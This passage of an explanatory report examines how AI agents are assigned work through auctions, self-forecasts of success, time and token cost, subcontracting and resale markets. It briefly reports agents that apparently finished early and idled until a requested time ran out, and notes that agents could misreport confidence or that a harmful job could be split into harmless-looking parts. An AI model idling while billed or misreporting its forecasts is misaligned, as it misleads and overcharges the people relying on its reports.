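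In the simulated auction, each model bid alone against a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the bid was lower, the model won and received the reserve price. This is a truthful mechanism, like a second-price auction. Fradkin and Krishnan set the penalty at $2 and drew 100 reserve prices for each task:

| Model | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect self-knowledge |
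|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |

A bid above $1 could not win. Even an agent with no costs had to state a chance of success above two thirds to bid below $1, and the average forecast of all three GPT models was lower. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks as Gemini but won about one sixteenth as many auctions.

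The contrast would be smaller with a smaller penalty. If the penalty were 20 cents, the agent that states 60% would bid 30 cents and win 70% of the time.

Gemini's profit, which makes overconfidence look like a good strategy, is hard to reconcile with a $2 charge for every failure. If Gemini won equally often on the tasks it could and couldn't solve, it would have collected about 39 cents per task and owed about 33 cents in penalties, leaving 6 cents before computing costs. The published profits seem to count a failure as zero rather than a $2 loss, which favors a bidder that wins nearly everything.

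### Showing a model its own record

Fradkin and Krishnan then repeated the forecasts with a "self-knowledge card" at the top of the prompt. The card summarised the model's results on the other tasks, including its success rate, the average chance of success it had forecast, and how far it had underestimated its token use. Claude Opus 4.5's card for one fault in SymPy, a mathematics library, showed that the model had solved 81.5% of the other 92 tasks after forecasting a 76.6% chance of success on average, and had used 2.4 times as many tokens as forecast. On 21 other SymPy tasks, it had solved 85.7% after forecasting 68.0%.

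| All six models together | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance (actual success 79.0%) | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Brier skill | −0.107 | −0.022 |
| Typical token forecast as a share of actual use | 19% | 25% |
| Auction profit per task | $0.085 | $0.082 |
| Shortfall from perfect self-knowledge | $0.24 | $0.23 |

The card brought the average forecast close to the true success rate, but the skill was still slightly negative, so the models would have forecast better by giving their overall success rate for every task. This explains why the auction hardly improved. Correcting the average helps the right kind of agent win more often, but it doesn't show which tasks that agent will fail.

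### Harder tasks and newer models

All six of those models have since been superseded, and newer models may not share the weakness. If a model over- or underestimates itself by a stable amount, a manager could correct its estimates by adding or subtracting that amount.

Agents' calibration varies with task difficulty. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder software tasks, of which they solved 35%, 22% and 27% respectively. Gemini's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%. Claude's estimates after reviewing its finished work averaged 61%. Claude had been slightly underconfident on the easier SWE-bench Lite tasks, where it stated 76.5%. Its success rate was 54 points lower on the harder tasks, but its confidence was only about 16 points lower. The two confidence figures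 come from different prompts at different stages of the work, but they suggest that confidence falls too little as tasks get harder.

The same experiment measured discrimination, which is how often a model, before starting, gave a higher probability of success to a task it would solve than to one it wouldn't. GPT did this 62% of the time, Claude 64% and Gemini 53%, while guessing would give 50%. With only 100 tasks, even the two better figures could be due to chance.

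In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary reported similar results for newer models in *Blind Spots*, using tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, with two small models that can run on a personal computer. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On the harder set, the overestimates were 15, 24 and 41 points.

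GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier set, where it solved 72.8% of tasks per attempt. A constant forecast of 72.8% would have scored about 0.20, so even the better-calibrated model appears to have done no better than that constant forecast.

A manager could have used such forecasts to choose the right agent on one of the tasks, but not on another. On the first, GLM-5.2's forecast was a 96% chance of success, and it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts. The small model Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was 18%, and it succeeded once. On the second task, both forecasts were 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. If the small model were cheaper, the manager would give it the contract and the task would fail.

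Models seem to use their forecasts when deciding which tasks to take on, so poor forecasts can lead to poor decisions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered older models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and it could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own forecasts, but they accepted too many contracts because those forecasts were too high.

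Some models improved as they saw their own failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at distinguishing tasks it could do from tasks it couldn't. It already gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks it could do, and this became useful once it started to turn down offers. GPT-4.1 also saw its own failures but kept accepting offers, and its profit stayed near zero.

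### Forecasting time and cost

A bid usually needs a completion time or a price as well as a chance of success. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three leading models to predict how long they would take on 222 tasks, including exam questions, office work and research projects. They then timed separate runs with no time limit:

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
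| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median actual time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical error, as a factor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Average overestimate, as a factor | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |

A typical error factor of 2.6 means that a ten-minute job might get a forecast of 26 minutes or of just under four. All three models' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual length of the tasks. Much of Sol's error was a steady overestimate, so a manager could improve its forecasts by dividing them by three. A fixed correction wouldn't work for Fable, whose forecasts were nearly right on average but too high on some tasks and too low on others.

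Finishing at a requested time is a different skill from predicting how long a task will take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the models how long to work, Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify, the agent had apparently finished and then slept until time was up. A manager that copies the time from a bid into the award as an instruction may therefore pay the contractor for waiting, so a deadline would be safer.

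Models tend to underestimate how many tokens a task will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models inspected 500 software faults and estimated the tokens each repair would take. All eight guessed too low. The correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39 at best, so even the best forecasts left about 85% of the variation unexplained. The largest errors were in input tokens, the text that a model reads. An agent rereads its growing history at every step, and a model that estimates mainly from the length of the repair would overlook this.

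Some of the error is unavoidable, because the same agent can approach the same task in very different ways. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each fault. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Human experts' difficulty ratings were also poor predictors of token use. About 7% of the faults that the experts expected a developer to fix within 15 minutes took more tokens than the average fault rated at over an hour.

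Forecasting also costs money. Claude Sonnet 4.5's token estimate cost 32% as much as the repair, and the estimates from two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the repair. If ten agents each spend 32% of the cost of a job preparing a bid, the bidding costs more than three times as much as the job. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% as much as the repair, so ten similar bidders would together spend less than 60% of the cost of the job.

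A contractor could revise its forecast during the work and warn the manager when the budget is likely to run out. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) found that five leading models did this badly. Their forecasts were consistently too optimistic, and they kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at judging the budget (about 0.35). The paper also found that training can improve budget judgment.

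### Training agents to forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of success at every step of simulated household tasks. After each attempt, Hathidara scored every forecast with a Brier-type rule, so the model did best by stating its true chance of success. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success rates in groups of similar forecasts, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it performed the tasks as well as before.

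The model learned mainly to predict, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The first skill is more useful for assigning work, because a manager has to choose a contractor before any attempt begins. But the model was trained on one kind of simulated task and was far weaker than current agents, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for varied software jobs.

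### Correcting confidence before the auction

A manager can also correct the agents' forecasts without changing the agents. Correction becomes more important as the number of bidders grows. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of success and state 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Their forecasts are right on average, but a manager that picks the highest forecast always gets the agent that states 80%.

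*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system built around such corrections. A planner model splits a question into steps and combines closely linked steps into units. For each unit, every suitable agent states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A calibrator, trained on public benchmarks with known answers, then replaces this number with a better estimate. It groups tasks by similarity of meaning, adjusts the stated confidence separately for each group, and looks up how often answers with that level of confidence were right. If a model has been right 60% of the time when it stated 95% confidence on similar tasks, the system uses 60%.

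A second, optional calibrator raises or lowers later estimates after each result while the system is running. It needs a reliable check of whether each answer was correct, such as a software test.

The system turns the corrected probability p into a bid:

bid = p^γ − β × C.

C combines the agent's price and slowness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest bid wins. The exponent γ is at most 1, and values below 1 shrink differences between high probabilities. The weight β determines how much C matters. Suppose γ is 1, one agent has a corrected chance of 75% and a C of 0.9, and another has 70% and 0.1. The first agent wins by 0.749 to 0.700 if β is 0.001, but the second wins by 0.69 to 0.66 if β is 0.1.

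Agora is an auction only in a loose sense, because agents don't name prices and no money changes hands. Each agent reports one number, and the system calculates the rest. The rules wouldn't stop an agent with its own interests from misreporting that number, but the experiments used ordinary models that had nothing to gain from winning.

The correction made a large difference to calibration. For the model Grok 4.1, the calibration error fell from 0.222 to 0.023, and for a vision model, Qwen3-VL, from 0.182 to 0.100. Zhou and colleagues also compared the final accuracy of the system with and without it, using two models in each test:

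| Benchmark | Single model | Auction without correction | Auction with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

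Without the correction, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that raw self-reports can make an assignment worse, because the auctions with and without the correction differ only in how they treat the reports.

The benefit of the whole system is less certain. On AIME, the improvement over the single model was about one problem out of 30. On MMLU-Pro, the system scored 71.9% with updates from the correct answers, which a real manager would rarely have. It scored 70.7% without them, and splitting the questions into steps without any auction already achieved 70.0%. On SciCode, a simpler method did better, scoring 45.4% by asking the cheaper model several times and calling the stronger one only if the answers disagreed.

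The largest gain was on SPIQA, where the two models had different strengths. Grok found the right passage 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen did better on the strictest reasoning test. The auction sent 81% of the searches to Grok. It sent about a third of the reasoning to Qwen, mostly the harder questions. A fixed rule that gave all the searches to Grok might have achieved some of the same gain.

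### Can the manager predict success without asking?

The self-knowledge card and Agora's calibrator both rely on an operator's records of past results. The operator could instead use those records to predict each agent's success without asking the agents. Bidders also can't inflate a central forecast.

There is good evidence for this objection. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a single predictor, trained on the past answers of many models, identified correct answers better than models trained to predict only their own correctness. It also predicted correctness better than the confidence stated by much larger models. If models had much private knowledge of their own abilities, one would expect the opposite.

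Kaddour and colleagues also found that rescaling GPT's forecasts to match its past results cut its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT was told to look for bugs in its own work. Zhou and colleagues also tested Agora on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Agora scored 54.3 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, while a router that looked for similar questions in past results, without asking the models anything, scored 54.1. With 500 questions, this difference is too small to show that either is better.

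However, a central record takes work to build. A manager needs about 60 attempts to estimate a success rate of around 80% to within ten percentage points. For 20 agents and 30 kinds of task, that makes 36,000 attempts, which would cost $36,000 at $1 each. Pooling data from similar agents and tasks reduces the number, but the manager has to start again, at least partly, when an agent's owner changes the model or its tools. Tools can matter a great deal. Fradkin and Krishnan found that GPT-5.2 solved 37 of 50 tasks in one environment and 24 in another.

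An agent can save effort by borrowing another agent's record. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. Their method stores a model's past tasks with its stated confidence and the actual outcomes. After a new attempt, it finds the 50 past cases most similar in task and confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. It then shows the model these cases, asks for a revised estimate, and averages this estimate with the calculated success rate. A record from a different model usually worked almost as well as the model's own, but not where the two models made different mistakes. This is a serious limitation for assigning tasks, because the manager's choice of agent matters most when the agents fail at different things.

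The method produces its estimate after the attempt, which is too late for a bid. A manager could adapt it by matching only on the task and a forecast made in advance, though this would probably be less accurate.

The objection therefore seems right for well-known agents that do many similar tasks, and weaker for new agents, unusual tasks and tools that the manager can't see. Agents can also look up facts that no record contains, such as the length of their queue, whether they still have access to a database, or what their owner currently charges. It would be sensible for agents to report these facts and for the manager to estimate their chance of success, possibly using the agents' own forecasts as one input. The manager can easily test whether the forecasts help by predicting success from the central records alone, then adding the forecasts and checking whether the predictions improve enough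 to justify asking for them.

Fradkin and Krishnan propose a similar system, in which the manager adjusts each bid for the bidder's record of accurate forecasts and reliable work. They also argue that a single probability and price are not enough, because an agent can often raise its chance of success by spending more. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time if it spends $1 and 80% if it spends $3. The larger budget is better for a task worth $10, with an average value after costs of $5 instead of $4, but the smaller budget is better for a task worth $5, at $1.50 instead of $1. The agent may not know what the task is worth to the manager, so it would have to offer both options and let the manager choose. That requires an accurate forecast for every budget, and current models struggle to give one even for a single attempt.

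## Dividing a task through subcontracts and resale

The Contract Net Protocol and the auctions both start with a task that somebody has already defined. The online shop announced two jobs, a repair and a set of tests, but its owner may have started with only a complaint that customers give up at the checkout. In most systems of language-model agents, a central controller turns such a complaint into tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan point out that even in the more flexible systems, the controller decides how to divide the work, which agent gets each part, and what to do after a failure. Agents can also divide the work among themselves, either by hiring subcontractors or by improving an unfinished job and selling it to the next agent.

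### Contractors that become managers

In Smith's protocol, a contractor can split its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager of the new contracts. Its contractors can do the same, so a hierarchy grows as the work proceeds, and nobody has to plan all of it in advance.

*Applications of the Contract Net Framework* divides the queens puzzle among processors through subcontracts. With four queens on a 4 × 4 board, for example, the top-level processor would put a queen in a different row of the first column on each of four boards and announce the boards as tasks. The contractor that gets the board with a queen in row 2 has only one safe square in the second column, in row 4. It adds a queen there and announces the new board as a task. After two more steps, a processor has a solution, with queens in rows 2, 4, 1 and 3. A contractor that starts with a queen in the corner has two safe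 squares in the second column, so it announces two boards, neither of which leads to a solution.

Each contractor reports success or failure to its manager, which reports to its own manager. A manager that has enough solutions terminates its remaining contracts, and its contractors then terminate their subcontracts. This stops unneeded searching without an instruction from the top-level manager. A processor that has handed out all its boards only has to handle occasional reports, so it can bid for other work.

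Smith also calculated how much time this could save. Suppose every position leads to three others and the search goes six moves deep, which makes 1,092 positions after the starting one. With enough processors, the speed-up over a single processor is about

positions / (depth × branches + (depth − 1) × h),

where h is the time it takes to hand over a task, as a multiple of the time it takes to generate a position. If handovers are instant, the search runs 61 times faster. If a handover takes as long as generating a position, the figure is 47. At ten times as long it is 16, and at a hundred times as long it is only two. A contractor should therefore stop dividing its task well before the pieces become as small as they could be.

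### When the division is wrong

Search is easy to divide. The branches don't affect each other, one success can be enough, and any processor with the right program can take any branch, so the manager picks the first bidder. Smith noted that a search is harder to share out if every branch has to succeed, and hardest if the branches have to come in a fixed order, because processors then stand idle waiting for each other's results. A lot of software work has to be done in a fixed order. For example, nobody can run the tests for a new payment form until the form exists.

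The parts can also fail to fit together. One agent may write code that sends prices in dollars while another writes code that expects cents. Both agents can pass their own tests and get paid, because neither contract covers the connection between the two pieces.

The best division may also depend on who will do the work. Suppose the shop wants to start selling gift cards. It could split the job by page, with one agent working on the basket and another on the payment page, or by layer, with one agent handling the database and another the design of both pages:

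| Division | Cost with two generalists | Cost with a database specialist and a design specialist |
|---|---|---|
| By page | $6 + $6 = $12 | $9 + $9 = $18 |
| By layer | $8 + $8 = $16 | $3 + $4 = $7 |

The shop should split the job by layer if the specialists are free and by page if they aren't. But it has to choose a division before it announces any tasks, and it learns who is free only from the bids that follow.

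Handing the whole job to a contractor only passes this problem to the contractor. A contractor that bids $10, expecting to hire the specialists for $7, loses $2 if they are busy and it has to pay the generalists $12. It could collect provisional bids from subcontractors before making its own, as the shipping companies in MARS did with their trucks, but then every layer of subcontracting adds a round of messages before the first award.

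### Bidding on the whole job or its parts

Robot teams have the same difficulty with missions such as "survey this area". Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2005), in *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, describe two common approaches. In one, a single agent divides the mission into simple tasks, then assigns them. In the other, robots receive complex tasks and each divides its own. Dias and colleagues warn that both can give results far from the best, because each approach fixes either the division or the assignment before considering the other.

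In *Market-based Multirobot Coordination Using Task Abstraction*, Zlot and Stentz (2003) auctioned task trees. A task tree has the whole job at the top, its parts below, and simple actions at the bottom. Robots can bid at any level, and a robot that wins a complex task can replace the auctioneer's division with a better one.

Suppose an auctioneer plans to survey an area from two viewpoints, one in the north and one in the south, and receives these bids:

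| | North viewpoint | South viewpoint | Whole area, by the robot's own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Robot 2 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Robot 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Robot 3 is near a hill from which it can see the whole area. If the auctioneer offered only the two viewpoints, Robots 1 and 2 would win them for a total of 11, and the auctioneer would not learn about the hill. With the tree, Robot 3 wins the whole area for 7. If Robot 3 breaks down, the lowest bid for the whole area is 12, so the auctioneer does better to assign the two viewpoints separately for 11, an option it would miss if it auctioned only the whole area.

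If each robot's prices for separate parts add up, the auctioneer can choose the winners easily by starting at the bottom of the tree, comparing the best bid for each task with the total for its parts, and keeping whichever is lower. Packages based on the tree avoid the rapid growth in combinations found in a general package auction, because any two of them are either nested or completely separate. Bidding takes more work, however, because a robot has to make its own plan for every complex task it prices. Zlot's thesis, *An Auction-Based Approach to Complex Task Allocation for Multirobot Teams* (2006), analyses this trade-off between better solutions and longer computing times.

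The first tests used a simulated survey mission. In *Market-based Multirobot Coordination for Complex Tasks*, Zlot and Stentz (2006) compared the method with existing ones in simulation and also ran it on one team of indoor robots and one of outdoor robots. Dias and colleagues report in their survey that task trees gave better solutions than the two-stage methods, but Zlot and Stentz co-wrote that survey, so it is not an independent assessment. It also lists dividing a task again during execution among the things robot markets could not yet fully do.

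Someone still has to propose the first tree in a tree auction. The auction would suit language-model agents when a task has several obvious, sensible divisions and the bidders know which they prefer. It would help less with a vague complaint about the checkout, where most of the difficulty is finding out what the job is.

### Buying and selling unfinished work

Resale can divide a task without an initial plan. In John Holland's bucket brigade algorithm of 1985, agents bid for the right to work on the current state of a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that produced that state, changes the state, and sells the result in the next auction. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues trace a line of later systems from Holland's algorithm in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In one of these systems, Eric Baum's Hayek, agents that ran out of money left the market and new ones replaced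 them.

Suppose the shop pays $10 for a working payment page. One agent, the tracer, finds the cause of the fault. The fixer writes the correction, and the tester checks and submits it. Prices might settle like this:

| Agent | Buys | Pays | Own cost | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracer | The fault report | $1 to the shop | $1 | $3 from the fixer | $1 |
| Fixer | The diagnosis | $3 to the tracer | $2 | $7 from the tester | $2 |
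| Tester | The corrected code | $7 to the fixer | $1 | $10 from the shop | $2 |

The shop pays $9 after deducting the $1 it received for the report. It deals only with the tracer and the tester and never has to judge how much the diagnosis contributed. The fixer makes that judgment when it decides what to pay.

The agents have to learn these prices. After one lucky success, the tester learns that corrected code is worth up to $9 to it (the $10 reward minus its $1 cost) and starts bidding for it. The fixer can then earn money by selling corrected code, so it learns that a good diagnosis is worth buying. The tracer benefits last, because the reward passes back through the chain one sale at a time. An agent that adds nothing loses money because it can't resell the job for more than it paid.

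All this depends on buyers recognising good work. If the fixer can't tell a correct diagnosis from a plausible but wrong one, it will pay the same for both, and a careless tracer will earn more than a careful one. The agents in the *Diagon* market would probably have had this problem, because they could hardly tell mediocre work from poor work.

### Second-price auctions and identical copies

Holland's agents paid their own bids, and nobody had proved that such a market would find the best sequence of steps. Chang and colleagues proved such a result for second-price auctions, in which bidders have no reason to misstate what a purchase is worth to them.

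In the example, corrected code is worth $9, a diagnosis is worth $7 ($9 minus the fixer's $2), and the original report is worth $6 ($7 minus the tracer's $1). Each figure is the final reward minus the lowest possible cost of the remaining work. If a rival fixer needed $5 to write the same correction, the diagnosis would be worth only $4 to it, so the cheaper fixer would outbid it. If every agent bids what winning is worth, given the best possible continuation, each auction picks the right agent for the next step. Together, these choices form the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that brings the highest total reward on average.

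An agent can't calculate these values at the start, so in Chang and colleagues' market it relies on the resale price. Honest bidding is then best for an agent if the other agents bid honestly too, because their bids determine what its own work will sell for. This is a weaker guarantee than in a single second-price auction, where honest bidding is best whatever the others do.

In this market the seller receives the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest. Suppose two testers value the corrected code at $9 and $8. The first could bid $50 and still pay $8, while the fixer would receive $50. Everyone earlier in the chain would then greatly overestimate what a correction is worth, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble. The wrong agent can also win permanently. If winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0, neither can gain by changing its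 bid, since the second agent would have to pay 100 to win.

The proposed remedy is to put at least two identical copies of every agent in the market. Two identical testers would both bid $9, so the buyer would pay what the seller received. With copies, bidding the true value is an equilibrium for every agent, and these bids produce the optimal policy.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach this equilibrium. Chang and colleagues tested whether they do on a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end within 20 moves. Agents without copies never learned the best policy, and their bids fell almost to zero when the seller received exactly what the buyer paid. When the seller received the highest bid and the buyer paid the second-highest, the agent for moving backwards sometimes outbid the agent for moving forwards, even with copies. The agents learned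 fastest when they had copies and the buyer paid the second-highest bid straight to the seller.

### Why copies earn nothing and a lone buyer breaks the chain

Gemp and colleagues point out that owners of real agents would have no reason to join a market full of copies. With two identical testers, the winner pays $9 for code worth exactly $9 to it and makes no profit. Its owner would earn the same by staying out of the market, without any risk. Owners also wouldn't copy their own agents, because the copies would compete away their profit, and they would try to stop rivals from copying their agents.

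Without competition, the chain of resales fails. If there is only one tester, it can offer a cent for the corrected code. The fixer can't recover the $2 it spent, so it stops buying diagnoses, and the tracer then has no customers.

The outcome depends on the auction rule. Suppose the corrected code is worth $9 to one tester and $7 to another. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the better tester might bid $8 to keep some profit:

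| Rule | With two testers | With only the better tester |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Buyer pays $8, seller receives $8 | Both amounts are close to zero |
| Second-price | Buyer pays $7, seller receives $9, platform adds $2 | Buyer pays nothing, seller receives $9, platform adds $9 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | Buyer pays $7, seller receives $7 | Both amounts are zero |

Gemp and colleagues tested all three rules in a simulated translation market. Each agent could translate from one language into one other, and a finished job paid $1. Translating from French to English cost 50 cents directly but 2 cents through Spanish. With one agent per language pair, the market collapsed under the first-price and credit-conserving rules. As agents went bankrupt, others lost their only competitors, so prices fell at earlier steps too. The ordinary second-price rule kept the sellers in business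 only because the platform paid them, for example 88 cents for a text in Spanish.

Adding competitors with slightly different costs solved this. With two agents per language pair, two of the four methods for learning to bid kept the market going, and with four agents, all four did. Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their other experiments. It needs no subsidy and usually passes more money back to earlier agents than the credit-conserving rule does.

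### Resale among language-model agents

In their experiments with language models, Gemp and colleagues trained only the small networks that set the agents' bids, not the language models. Each network estimates the current state's value to its agent, which is the expected resale price minus the cost of running the model. It then multiplies this value by a shading factor between 0 and 1 to leave room for profit.

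The most successful method, mirror descent, lowers the factor after a win and raises it after a loss, with larger changes when the value is uncertain. Suppose an agent values a state at $9 and has a factor of 0.8, so it bids $7.20. With a step size of 0.1, a win moves the target factor to 0.72, which gives a bid of about $6.50, and a loss moves it to 0.88, which gives a bid of about $8.

The News Market tests this on research questions about 1,000 invented corporate and scientific scandals, which models can't answer from memory. Four kinds of publisher hold separate documents. Two agents compete to search each collection, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones, and a sales agent writes the final answer. HotpotQA is an existing set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. There, ten agents hold one paragraph each and three others compete to write the answer. Gemp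 and colleagues compared these markets with a single controller that alternated between reasoning and looking things up:

| | News Market: success | News Market: cost per task | HotpotQA: success | HotpotQA: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Controller with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |
| Market of Flash-Lite agents | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |

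In the News Market, the agents came close to the larger model's success rate for about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, the market did no better than a controller using the same small model and cost eight times as much. Almost all of that cost came from an assessor, a central model that rates at every step how useful each agent would be. The agents cost 0.019 cents per task.

The assessor also makes the market less decentralised than it sounds. The bidding networks in these two tests worked from its ratings, not from the text. In the News Market, the designers instructed it to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 while important facts were missing and to favour the agents that could find them, which set much of the order of the work in advance. The bidders also learned from earlier tasks, while the controllers had only written instructions, so some of the gain may come from training rather than trading.

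The News Market's success depended heavily on how agents learned to bid. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, its success rate was only 40%. Gemp and colleagues explain that profits shrink as competitors improve. PPO compared the profit from each win with larger past profits, so it scored the win as worse than expected and learned to bid too little.

PPO did well on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. There, agents bid to propose a solution, check it or refine it, and a submitter bids to hand it in. The work stops when the submitter wins, so the auction decides how much effort each problem gets:

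| Method | Accuracy | Average refinements |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always one refinement | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always two refinements | 71.8% | 2 |
| Controller that decides when to refine | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The gain of about two percentage points over the controller is unlikely to be due to chance. But this controller, too, had instructions but no training, and this market also used an assessor.

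*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a changing population. Agents bid for the right to act and pay one another. Successful agents persist and mutate, while new ones replace those that go bankrupt. According to the project's website, the system outperformed stronger single-model systems in areas such as mathematics, finance and chip design. Gemp and colleagues object that its agents are not really economic actors, because they don't adjust their behaviour to earn more. In their view, the money mainly determines which agents survive.

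A resale chain also does everything in sequence. Each of Gemp and colleagues' agents has to wait for the previous one to finish, whereas Smith's processors could search many boards at once. If the repair and the tests can be done at the same time, subcontracting will finish them sooner. *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Gemp and colleagues contrast with their own work, describes a market in which contractors auction parts of their tasks to subcontractors. Its bidders estimate only their own costs, and a single model estimates what the work is worth.

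### Responsibility along a chain

When a job passes through several agents, someone has to be responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for this but have not tested them. Under their "contract-first decomposition", an agent may hand over a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or would take too many resources to check, the agent divides the task further until each part suits an available check, such as an automatic test. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest drafting several ways to divide the task and collecting estimates for each from the market before choosing one.

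Dividing a job until every part has its own test makes payment easier, but the parts may still not fit together. For example, one contractor's code might send an amount in dollars to another's code that expects cents, even though both passed their tests. A manager who divides a job this way would also need to test the combined result, and someone would have to be responsible for making it pass.

Tomašev and colleagues would hold the contractor that divided the job responsible for the subcontracted work. Suppose a shop hires B to add gift cards, and B hires C to write the database code. The shop has no contract with C. B checks C's code, signs a report on it, and delivers the report with the finished work. The shop then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. If C's code loses customers' balances, the shop claims its losses from B, and B has to recover them from C. This gives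 B a strong reason to choose C carefully, provided B can pay.

Each subcontractor should have access to less data than the agent that hired it. B may need to change the whole checkout, but it should give C access only to the gift-card records, not to customers' payment details. This limits the damage if someone takes control of C.

Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts to state how much compensation a contractor gets if the manager cancels its task. They suggest that an agent that abandons a task could pay any increase in price if the manager has to auction it again.

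Instructions can also drift as they pass down a long chain. If each handover has a 5% chance of distorting what the customer wanted, a job that passes through five handovers has a 23% chance of being distorted at least once. An agent that carries out any request that looks permissible will pass the mistake on. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests. They also propose "liability firebreaks" at set points in the chain, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human customer for new authority. They recognise that people who receive too many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

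A dishonest customer can also split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. An agent that sees only one part is unlikely to notice the harm. Tomašev and colleagues also propose a permanent record of who passed what to whom, which would help investigators reconstruct the job afterwards but would not stop the agents from doing it.

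## Auctions compared with central routing among AI agents

Resale prices and liability rules matter only if the agents' owners can gain or lose money. In most experiments with language models, one research team runs all the agents and pays for everything. Researchers may still call such a system a market, so anyone comparing markets with routers first has to check which kind each system is.

### Telling a market from a router

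Four questions help:

1. Who estimates each agent's cost and chance of success? In a market the agents do, from information that the manager lacks. In a router the operator does.
2. Who pays for a failed attempt? If the online shop covers A's computing costs whatever happens, A's owner loses nothing when A bids for repairs that it will fail.
3. Do payments change what the agents do? An operator can check by removing the payments and running the system again. If the agents make the same bids and get the same tasks, the payments were only bookkeeping.
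4. Who chooses? In a market both sides do, as in Smith's protocol. An agent behind a router takes whatever it gets.

Whether a system is called an auction matters because the theorems about honest bidding apply only to agents whose objectives include the payments. A system without payments may assign tasks very well, but that would be evidence for its prediction method rather than for markets.

Some systems from earlier sections combine features of auctions and central routing. Agora, by Zhou and colleagues, collects each agent's stated confidence but corrects it centrally and pays nobody, so it is a router that consults its agents. IEMAS charges clients prices that give them a reason to report honestly, but a central component predicts each agent's cost and answer quality, so it is a market for the clients and a router for the agents. The resale system of Gemp and colleagues comes closer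 to a full market because its bidding networks learn from their own profits, though a central model rates the agents and one team owned them all.

### SALE: bidding with a plan

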